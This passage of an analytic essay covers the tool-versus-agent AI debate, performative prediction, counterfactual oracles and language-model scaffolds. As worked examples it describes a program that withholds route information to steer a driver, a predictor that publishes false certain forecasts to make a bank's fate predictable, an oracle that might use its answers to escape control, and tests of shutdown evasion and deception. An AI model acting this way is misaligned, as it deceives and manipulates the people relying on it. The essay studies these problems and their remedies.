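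The best plan may also be too complicated for the user to follow. Karnofsky pointed out that ordinary software often gives good explanations of its output. Yudkowsky answered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films. It blended 107 algorithms, which made it much harder to understand than Google Maps. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways to see why it made its recommendations, and had used them to improve it.

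Yudkowsky also worried about the summary of the plan. A program that explains a plan has to choose an explanation, so it needs a standard for a good one. If the standard is that the user ends up with an accurate understanding, the program needs a model of what the user will understand, which is hard to build. If the standard is that things turn out well by the program's own measure, the best explanation may be false.

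Karnofsky quotes an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals "in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan how to acquire knowledge and find a good answer among countless bad ones. Karnofsky found this vague. Ordinary software also finds good answers among many bad ones, and he thought the passage did not explain why a more powerful program couldn't do so the same way.

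### Three routes and a carsick child

The program does much of the selecting before a user sees a recommendation. Suppose it scores routes by travel time alone, but a parent driving a carsick child across some hills would drive an extra half minute to avoid each sharp bend.

| Route | Minutes (the program's score) | Sharp bends | Cost to the parent (minutes + ½ × bends) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain pass | 50 | 40 | 70 |
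| Valley road | 54 | 24 | 66 |
| Motorway | 60 | 2 | 61 |

The program ranks the pass first, the valley road second and the motorway third, while the parent would rank them in the opposite order. If the program displays only its top route, the parent takes the pass. Displaying all three routes with their times doesn't help, because the pass still looks best. If the program displays the top two and mentions the bends, the parent can switch to the valley road but never sees the motorway. The parent finds the best route only if the program displays the motorway and mentions the bends.

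The main difficulty with saying that the tool leaves the decision to the user is that whoever chose to score routes by minutes, perhaps because minutes are easy to measure, had already settled much of the outcome. The user only chooses among the remaining routes. The parent could at least see the bends on the map, and could turn round after the first few, but few other kinds of plan come with a map that shows such problems.

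*Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) gives an extreme example. If people asked a very capable planner how to prevent human suffering, its top-ranked plans might be ways to kill everyone, since the dead don't suffer. Such a list would still be useful, because people could see that the plans were scored wrongly and correct the scoring. But a real plan would look more like a long series of payments, emails and computer commands, and people would depend on the summary to understand where it led.

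Armstrong concludes that the standard for a good summary plays the same role as an agent's goal and is just as hard to get right. It is also hard to test. A driver finds out within the hour whether a route summary was accurate, but nobody can run that check on a plan that would change the whole future.

### Choosing a route and choosing a display

A defender of tools can reply that a search inside a program is not an action, however much it leaves out. This is right, but only if the program searches over the right things. Let T(a) be the time that route a takes if somebody drives it. A program that reports the quickest route calculates

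$$a^* = \arg\min_a T(a)$$

and displays the result. Another program might search over the messages it could put on the screen:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m T(\text{the route the driver takes after seeing } m)$$

If the parent sees only the times, they choose the pass, which takes 50 minutes. If they also see the bends, they choose the motorway, which takes 60. The second program will therefore leave out the bends. Nobody told it to hide anything and it doesn't control the car, but by its measure leaving them out saves ten minutes. Nothing in the first program's calculation favours leaving them out, because that calculation doesn't include the driver's reaction to the screen.

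By the definitions used here, the first program decides but does not act. The second acts, because it chooses what to display based on how that will affect the driver. Karnofsky's distinction between reporting and executing does not separate the two programs, since both only report. A commenter on Armstrong's post made a better distinction, describing a tool as concerned only with "correctly reporting the plans that give the highest values for P".

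The two sides also use "agent" in different senses. Yudkowsky mostly discusses programs that search powerfully, whatever they do with the result, while Karnofsky discusses whether the result takes effect without a person acting on it. Yudkowsky shows that a powerful tool makes many decisions, by standards that its designers may find hard to write down. He does not show that a tool selects its reports for their effects when nobody has built or trained it to.

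Training could easily do this by accident, as with the recommender that learned from past clicks. If a company tunes the display to get more drivers to accept the suggested route, the tuning will favour leaving out the bends.

Even the first program can go wrong in this way if its estimate of T accounts for what drivers do on the road. Armstrong points out that people can stop a plan halfway, so a planner that allows for this will favour plans that nobody stops. Many of those are good plans, but they would also include a route whose bends all came after the last place to turn round.

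### "What would happen if" and "what should I do"

A program needs some standard of better and worse to answer "What should I do?" It can answer "What would happen if I took the motorway?" just by predicting a 60-minute drive with two sharp bends. The parent supplies both the option and the standard, much as the physician supplied the threshold for the vaccine.

The program still has to select which consequences to mention, though the parent can ask about bends. A bigger drawback is that the parent has to think of the motorway before asking about it. There were 3.5 billion possible routes, and most of the effort went into finding the good ones. Someone could write a short program that runs the same query on every plausible route and keeps the best result. The decision criterion would then be in the short program, where the user could at least read it.

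The wording of the question also matters. One commenter on the reposted objection notes that a program can predict what would happen if people carried out a plan, or what would happen if the program output it. "What would happen if I took the motorway?" is a question about roads, while "What would happen if you recommended the motorway?" is partly about the program's own influence. A system that only answers the second kind of question is still predicting, but if it also uses those predictions to choose what to recommend, it is in the same position as the program that hid the bends.

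### Why users might prefer agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that even if people can build tools, they will replace them with agents, for one reason to do with economics and another to do with learning.

The economic reason is that advice is usually a substitute for what people want. Drivers don't want excellent directions, they want to be at their destination without having to drive. A person who checks every step also limits how fast the whole process can go. If the person accounts for a fraction h of the total time, then however fast the rest becomes,

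$$\text{maximum speed-up} = \frac{1}{h}$$

In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading system. As long as the firm keeps the overseer, it can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, but a rival that removes the overseer can exceed that limit.

The same process has a longer history in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the programs and picked among their suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 victories increasingly came from human errors that the opposing program could exploit, including clicks on the wrong square.

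Events have mostly favoured this argument. One commenter on the 2023 look back credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the generative AI boom, but thought Gwern's prediction was winning because people were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. In a 2019 report, Drexler predicted that narrow tools would win out economically, but the leading AI companies have since put a great deal of effort into agents.

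The best-known measure of what these agents can do comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models do these tasks themselves, so the trend shows how quickly the benefit of letting a system carry out its own plans is growing.

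The individual figures are rough. Cotra gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for one model released early in 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

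Benchmarks may also overstate what models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work is that much harder to hand over, people will have to keep checking AI's work for longer than the METR trend suggests. That would slow the change Gwern predicted, but OpenAI and Google already use AI for their own research.

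### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that selects its own data and computations learns more from them. Suppose a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a learner wants to find its melting point to within about a degree. If the learner tests random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand tests. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs only ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this kind, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error rate ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

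The essay describes such choices at every level of an AI system. A neural network can choose which parts of a sentence to focus on and how long to keep computing. A training process can choose the examples it will learn most from, and a search program can design the network. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from human games. It then improved from professional level to well beyond any human by playing against itself.

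Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can't do worse than tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can match any tool, and it can do better where actions help. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. But the proof covers only performance. An agent that only communicates is not necessarily a tool, because it may still choose what it communicates for the effect, as the program that hid the bends did.

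Most of the choices in the essay are decisions, not actions. Selecting the next training photo changes what the system learns, and AlphaGo's games against itself changed nothing outside the computer. The resource claim is compatible with these choices, but experiments require physical action. A robot arm that learns to grip by trying has to move things, just as Adam had to grow yeast.

Recent evidence supports the argument about computation. Current models usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which lets them spend more steps on the hard parts. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the length of tasks models can complete without this reasoning has doubled only about once a year, while METR's figure doubles every 3.6 months. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the recent progress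 depends on letting models work through a problem, which they can do without acting on anyone.

The evidence for the argument is strongest where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. Progress has been weaker on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system benefits less from choosing what to study if it gets no reliable signal about whether it chose well.

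Gwern expected AI systems to help design their successors, and this has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up that company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main conclusion is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Research done by AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

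### Being outcompeted is not being impossible

Both arguments are about what people will choose to build. Steamships took most trade away from sailing ships, but sailing ships could still cross oceans. The argument from competition even assumes that tools exist, since it compares agents with them. The evidence counts against Karnofsky's expectation that AGI would be a tool by default, but leaves open whether a system can add to its knowledge without being an agent.

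The advantage of agents also varies with the task. An overseer greatly slows high-speed trading but adds little delay where other steps are slow. If an experiment takes ten weeks and a scientist spends a day reviewing the plan, removing the scientist shortens the work from 71 days to 70. Keeping the scientist may still lower the quality of the work somewhat if the system has better judgement.

Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the right response was security measures to stop them.

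Such measures would have to deal with how small the difference is between a tool and an agent. Several readers of Karnofsky's objection replied that anyone with the technology for a tool also has the technology for an agent. This follows from his own definition, in which the two programs share their first step. Someone with access to the code can replace the instruction to display the plan with one to execute it, without changing the part that models the world.

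## The bank-run forecast: predictions that change what they predict

If an app tells enough drivers that a route is the fastest, the route fills up and the prediction becomes wrong. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which change the outcomes they predict. Storing probabilities instead of verdicts worked well for the vaccine batch, but publishing a probability can change what happens to a bank.

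*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), by the sociologist who coined the term, tells the story of the Last National Bank, a fictional bank that is in good health one Wednesday in 1932. A rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens others into joining, and by the end of Thursday the bank really cannot pay. The rumour was false when it started, but whoever spread it can now point to the closed bank as proof. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict. In a footnote, he mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it fails to come true.

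### The Predict-O-Matic

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published a short story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine whose only task is learning to predict as accurately as possible. The people around it argue about whether it could do harm. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* picks out four of their worries.

One worry is Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. If the machine predicts that stocks will rise, people buy and stocks rise, but a prediction that they will fall would also come true. Something has to determine which prediction the machine gives. Another worry is that rewarding accuracy favours a predictable world, even an unpleasant one. A third is that in prediction markets, where people bet on events, a trader who can influence an event could bet on an unlikely outcome and then make it happen. Finally, a part of the machine might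 start to plan. In the story, a cluster of connections survives training because it supplies useful information, which lets it distort some answers for its own purposes without being removed.

If the first two worries are right, they seriously weaken the resource claim, because they apply to any system that people grade on accuracy and whose answers they read.

### When a false forecast scores best

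Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's probability *p* that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers react, so the true probability *q* depends on the published one:

$$q = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

If the newspaper publishes 0, there is still a 10% chance of a run, and if it publishes 1, the chance is 90%. The only fixed point, meaning a figure that is still correct after people have read it, is 0.5, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

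A common way to grade forecasts is by squared error, which is (1 − *p*)² if the run happens and *p*² if it does not. The expected error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right-hand side measures how far the published figure is from the true probability, and the second measures how unpredictable the bank is. A forecaster who cannot influence the bank can reduce only the first term, and does so by publishing the true probability, which is why squared error is a proper scoring rule. A forecaster with influence can also reduce the second term.

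| Published *p* | True *q* | Inaccuracy, (*p* − *q*)² | Unpredictability, *q*(1 − *q*) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The correct forecast has the worst expected score. A predictor that takes its own influence into account will publish 0 or 1, even though both are false, because either makes the bank's future much easier to predict.

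The score also rewards accuracy equally whether the forecast calms depositors or ruins the bank. If the true probability were 0.12 + 0.8*p*, publishing 0 would give an expected error of 0.12 and publishing 1 would give 0.08. The predictor would therefore forecast a run with certainty, and the bank would have a 92% chance of one. Although the system only outputs a number and aims only for accuracy, choosing this forecast is an action by the definitions used here, because the system selects the number for its effect on depositors and would choose another if they stopped reading the newspaper.

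### What happens under retraining

Now suppose the system does not consider its influence. The newspaper publishes a figure for many similar banks, counts how many suffer runs, and retrains the system to report that frequency. If the newspaper first publishes 0, runs occur at 10% of the banks, so it publishes 0.1 next. The frequency then rises to 0.18 and 0.244. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5, so the figure is about 0.45 after ten rounds and 0.49 after twenty. A system that started at 1 would come down toward 0.5 in the same way.

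Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of this process. They write *D*(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that results when people respond to a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on the outcomes it brings about itself:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the outcomes this model produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. For the bank, forecasts of 0 and 1 are optimal and a forecast of 0.5 is stable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and outcomes do not change too sharply with the model. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026)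 reports that researchers have extended such results to neural networks.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together, but how close depends on how strongly people react. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a range of influence in which retraining still converges, but to the point with the highest performative risk. For squared error, that range is between 0.5 and 1, and the influence in the bank example is 0.8. If the newspaper started with a forecast of 0, its average error would therefore rise from 0.10 towards 0.25 as its forecasts became more truthful. An editor who looked only at the error might conclude that retraining was broken and tell the engineers to minimise the error directly, which would reward the manipulation that retraining had avoided.

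A stable forecast can also be useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples in which predictions match outcomes perfectly on average but explain none of the variation in outcomes. If the newspaper publishes a 0.5 probability of a run for every bank and half of them suffer runs, the forecast is accurate on average but does not help anyone choose a bank.

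Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.6 unless the published figure reaches 0.4, at which point the central bank steps in and the chance drops to 0.05. Any figure below 0.4 is too low and any figure from 0.4 up is too high, so with retraining the forecast swings between 0.6 and 0.05 forever. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible for this kind of reason. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani used a fixed-point theorem to prove that correct forecasts do exist under certain conditions. The important condition is that outcomes respond continuously to the forecast, which rules out a jump like the one the central bank causes at 0.4.

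There can also be several correct forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) describes a bank for which 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points. Retraining settles on 0.1 if the first forecast is below 0.6, and on 0.9 if it is above. The starting number an engineer chooses could therefore determine whether the bank has a 10% or a 90% chance of failing, even if every later forecast is truthful.

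The designer objection applies to this case, and more evidence cannot settle it. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would each be correct if published, and they have the same expected squared error, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than accuracy. A system that chooses 0.1 in order to save the bank is acting, even if the result is welcome. It is not acting if its starting point determines the forecast, but people may prefer to make such a choice themselves.

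### Does training count the effect of the forecast?

A predictor moves towards 0.5 or away from it depending on whether its training takes the forecast's influence into account. Most models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model in the direction that reduces its error. For the bank, the full slope of the expected error is

$$\frac{dE}{dp} = 2(p-q) + 0.8(1-2p)$$

The first part treats the chance of a run as given and pulls the forecast towards it. The second part comes from the forecast's influence on depositors. At *p* = 0.4, the true probability is 0.42. The first part is −0.04, which would raise the forecast slightly. The second is +0.16, which is four times as large and would lower it. Ordinary gradient descent uses only the first part, because it treats past bank runs as fixed data and has no information about how those outcomes would have changed with a different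 forecast.

Other parts of the training process can bring the second part back. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a simple prediction task. A learner had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so its best guess for each was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict on the next step. Ordinary gradient descent learned to guess zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners then guessed more than 0.5, because those that did had easier numbers to predict later and so were more likely to be copied.

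Both versions used the same measure of error. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained this way also changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists more ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence without anyone training it to. It might search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Companies might keep whichever forecasting product has the best record, which is the same kind of selection as in Krueger's experiment. Or a model trained only on historical data might recognise, once in use, that it can affect outcomes, and generalise badly.

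People disagree about how likely a predictor is to recognise this. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argues that a predictor might represent itself as another object in the world, much as a neuroscientist learns about their own brain from the outside. In the replies, Evan Hubinger objects that training favours simple models, and that using the same machinery to make predictions and to represent the predictor is simpler than storing the same information twice. Lukas Finnveden argues that a model trained on outcomes it has influenced should eventually find self-fulfilling predictions, while one trained on data it could not affect, and then frozen, probably would not. His answer seems the most useful of the three, because engineers can control which data they use, whereas it is hard to tell how a large model represents itself. But it does not rule out the bad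 generalisation that Hudson describes.

The Scientist AI design goes further and requires consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of the system's deployed outputs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) points out that such a system can still forecast those effects.

Even without any such incentive, a predictor and its users can shape events together. Demski gives the example of a person who often asks the machine what they will do and then tends to do it. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the next prediction makes them more regular still. The predictions that last are the ones that work best as suggestions. The machine and the person together find self-fulfilling predictions, even though nothing in the machine searches for them. The borrower and the library could form an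 agent in a similar way, except that the person here need not have a goal.

### Changing the scoring rule

The usual guarantee for proper scoring rules has never covered forecasts that influence the events they predict. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated the assumption in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person asking could affect the event, and most later work has assumed the same. A different scoring rule might still do better than squared error.

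The logarithmic scoring rule, which designers use to train language models, gives an infinite penalty for publishing 0 if the event then happens. This stops the predictor from publishing 0 or 1 for the bank, but it does not make the forecast correct. The best-scoring figures are about 0.04 and 0.96, but after the newspaper publishes 0.04, the true chance of a run is 0.13.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, even when there is exactly one correct forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly correct. The error is smaller when the forecast only weakly influences the outcome, but it doesn't disappear. For example, if publishing a forecast *p* made the true probability 0.24 + 0.2*p*, the correct forecast would be 0.3. But a predictor graded on squared error would score best by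 publishing 0.23, which would make the true probability 0.29. In simulations with five possible outcomes, errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common.

Oesterheld and colleagues offer a partial remedy for questions with two outcomes. If the forecast's influence has a known limit, they can construct a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as anyone wants. The rule makes the penalty for a small misstatement grow exponentially with *p*, so that influencing the outcome is never worth the loss of accuracy. For the bank, a rule of this type could lead the predictor to publish 0.55 when the true chance is 0.54. But the penalty for a small misstatement would be about 600,000 times as large near two thirds as near one half, and a system trained on such a rule might hardly learn to tell 0.4 from 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that any rule with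 this guarantee has very uneven penalties, and that no rule can give the guarantee for three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also constructs rules that deter manipulation, in a model of yes-or-no questions that includes audits.

Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. A central bank could ask how likely the bank is to survive with a loan and how likely without one. The forecast affects the outcome only through the response, so both answers can be correct whatever the central bank decides. But the predictor can now influence that decision. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm, applied here to the bank. Suppose the bank survives with probability 0.5 if it gets the loan and 0.25 if it does not. If the predictor reports both figures truthfully, the central bank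 lends, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it instead reports a probability of only 0.2 with a loan, the central bank refuses to lend, so the false figure is never tested. The predictor's expected score is then −0.56, which is better because the outcome is easier to predict without a loan.

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors and grade each on how much better it does than the others. If the central bank chooses the more predictable option, every predictor's raw score rises equally, so no predictor's grade improves. Hudson proves that truthful reports are then an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the central bank picks the option it would prefer if it knew the truth. In toy experiments, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate even where the environment rewarded it. The training also removed manipulation that models had already learned,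 faster and more fully than taking away the reward for it did.

The main proof assumes that all the predictors have the true probabilities. If one predictor had better information than its rival about what would happen without a loan, its expected margin of victory would be larger if the central bank refused to lend, so it would again have an incentive to discourage the loan. This resembles the worry about betting markets in Demski's story, where a trader profits from outcomes others did not foresee.

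### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The oldest of these remedies is the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody sees what it wrote. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes it under the pessimistic assumption that a system which only answers questions is extremely capable and would use its answers to escape human control if that earned it more reward.

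After the oracle answers a question, a random process occasionally triggers an "erasure". The answer then stays hidden from people, an automatic system waits to see what happens, and the oracle receives a score for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the oracle gets nothing. Its reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where *o* is the answer, *F* is the quantity it predicts, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle does not know in advance which case it is in, so it does best to answer as if nobody will read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same thing in a diagram of causes and effects, in which no path leads from the real world, where people read the answer, to the oracle's reward.

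Suppose the chance of a run is 0.3 if the newspaper prints no forecast. The oracle reports 0.3. Reporting 0 or 1 would not improve its score, because depositors never see the answers that are scored. When the newspaper prints 0.3, the chance becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. The published figure is therefore four percentage points too low, but the system did not choose it for its effect. The design also avoids having several correct forecasts or none, because the chance of a run without a published forecast is a single number.

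The error can be larger. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted amount. A company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions, but when people read the predictions, profits came out 30% above them however long the training went on.

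The design has practical limits too. The automatic system must be able to check the answer and must be safe from manipulation. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, the answer is useful only if they still test the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the prediction. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is erased, because the first oracle could then be predicting a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and a forecast would again influence the outcome. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle learns from only that question, and people have to manage without a forecast for it.

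In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. Each forecast the newspaper prints gives it data about banks whose depositors have read a forecast, but makes it harder to find out what would have happened if they hadn't. The oracle learns what happens when depositors haven't read a forecast, but nothing about how they react to one.

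People who ask for a warning often want to know what would happen if no one read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. In the summer of 2014, one forecast projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody stepped up the response. The actual number was far lower, and people later credited the forecast with helping to prompt the international effort that contained the disease. A system graded on what happened after publication would have been penalized for that forecast, while a counterfactual oracle would have had no incentive to lower its estimate.

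A bank run is different because publishing a warning can cause it. If depositors withdrew their money whenever the published chance exceeded 0.25, the oracle would still report 0.3, and publishing that figure would make the bank fail. Training gives the oracle no incentive to cause or prevent the run, so the newspaper has to decide whether to print the figure.

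## Language models: stored knowledge that a program can put to work

The newspaper's editor could read a forecast of a bank run and decide not to print it. A short program can take the editor's place and send all of a model's output to a website, a mail server or a bank. Engineers call such a program a scaffold, and today's AI agents mostly consist of a language model with a scaffold around it. Because the model alone looks much like a library, language models are a good test of whether a store of knowledge remains a resource once somebody connects it to a program that acts on its output.

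### What the weights hold

A language model reads some text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word:

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far};\ \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights. Training adjusts them on an enormous amount of text until the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that came next. Predicting well takes some knowledge of grammar, chemistry and how people talk on different occasions, and the weights come to store this knowledge. Developers usually freeze the weights after training, so people can question the model without changing them.

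*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a typical predictive model as a fixed function, such as a translator that turns one string of text into another. Drexler's short essay *Why intelligence isn't a thing* compares learning and doing in people. A child may learn quickly but have few skills, while an expert with a certain kind of amnesia, like a model with fixed weights, may have great skill but learn nothing new.

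Such a model does not yet add to its stored knowledge. If it works out a proof, the proof is lost unless somebody saves it. The stored knowledge grows when developers train the weights further, or when a program keeps the model's answers in a file and shows them to the model later.

Besides facts, a model's weights contain tendencies to answer, refuse, persist or give up, which books do not have. According to the survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), pretraining (on general text) and post-training (the later stages, which shape how a model responds) determine the knowledge, reasoning and behaviour available in the weights.

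### A loop around the model

A scaffold can be very short:

```
record = instruction
repeat up to 30 times:
    output = model(record)
    if output is a final answer:
        return output
    result = run(output)
    record = record + output + result
```

The `run` step carries out whatever the model wrote, such as a web search, some code or a payment. Suppose the instruction is to hire the cheapest van in Leeds for Friday. On the first pass, the model writes a search request, `run` performs the search, and the scaffold adds the prices to the record. On the second pass, the model reads the record and writes a request to book a van at £48. If the hire firm replies that someone else has taken that van, the scaffold adds the reply to the record, and on the next pass the model requests one at £55.

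Together, the model and scaffold pass the adaptation test for agents. If the firm's "book" button began to cancel reservations, and its replies made this clear, the system would stop using the button. Replacing `run(output)` with a command that prints the output and stops would leave the weights unchanged, and the model would still write its search request, but no van would be booked. Karnofsky's tool and agent also differed by a single step, but his program worked out its whole plan before that step, while the model in the loop develops its plan as results come back.

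Whether there is an agent here depends on whether the scaffold is counted as part of the system. The model alone is a function from text to text, and what happens to the text afterwards does not alter that function. Combined with the scaffold, it forms a system that can take actions such as hiring vans. People who argue about whether language models "want" things often have different systems in mind. In the discussion around *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one participant describes wanting as a spectrum and holds that suitable prompts and agent loops move a system along it. This describes the combined system well, but it can obscure whether someone changed the model or the scaffold.

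### Weights, loop or instruction

Changing one part at a time helps show which part determines each decision. If the user writes "nearest" instead of "cheapest", the same weights and loop will hire a different van. Without `run`, the system can't hire a van at all. With another company's weights, it might ask before paying, or accept a £500 deposit that the first model would have turned down. Neither the instruction nor the loop mentioned deposits, so the weights determined that decision, through a standard the model picked up in training that perhaps nobody chose. Most real instructions leave much more unspecified than this one.

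*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) measures how much an instruction can change a model's behaviour. It uses InstrumentalEval, a set of tasks that test whether a model's answers include behaviour such as evading shutdown or deceiving people. A short suffix added to each prompt either encouraged or discouraged such behaviour. In a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion weights, tuned to follow instructions, the rate of such behaviour was about 82% with the encouraging suffix and under 3% with the discouraging one. In the version of the same size without this tuning, the gap was only 35 percentage points, and the discouraging suffix worked less well. The instruction therefore largely determined the tuned model's behaviour, but only because post-training had made the weights responsive to instructions.

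The weights also affect how hard a model works at the goal it receives. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models do not fully use their abilities when a larger task calls for them. Agents have improved a great deal since then. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that one agent stuck to its goal when its surroundings changed without becoming harder, but could be swayed by irrelevant cues that looked like goals.

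A decision can be spread across several calls to the model, because each output changes what the model reads next. Two versions of a model can start on the same task and soon face different situations. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) therefore examines whether training by reward helps an agent get into better positions or act better once it is in them. In the van example, a careless first search could rule out the best van before any prices were compared.

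### Why Drexler expects no drive to survive

Drexler thinks people expect AI systems to have goals of their own because every other intelligent thing they know is an animal. *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026, calls this expectation the creature frame. It proposes treating intelligence as a resource rather than an entity, with AI as a pool of abilities that people can combine and direct.

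His argument begins with selection. Every animal's ancestors all lived long enough to reproduce, so brains had to serve survival, whatever else they do. Training keeps changes to a model's weights that reduce errors on a task, regardless of whether they help the model continue to exist. Even a poor early version provides the starting weights for the next one, whereas an animal that dies before reproducing passes on nothing. Drexler's 2019 report lists continuous existence, self-modification and acting on the world as necessary for organisms but optional for engineered systems.

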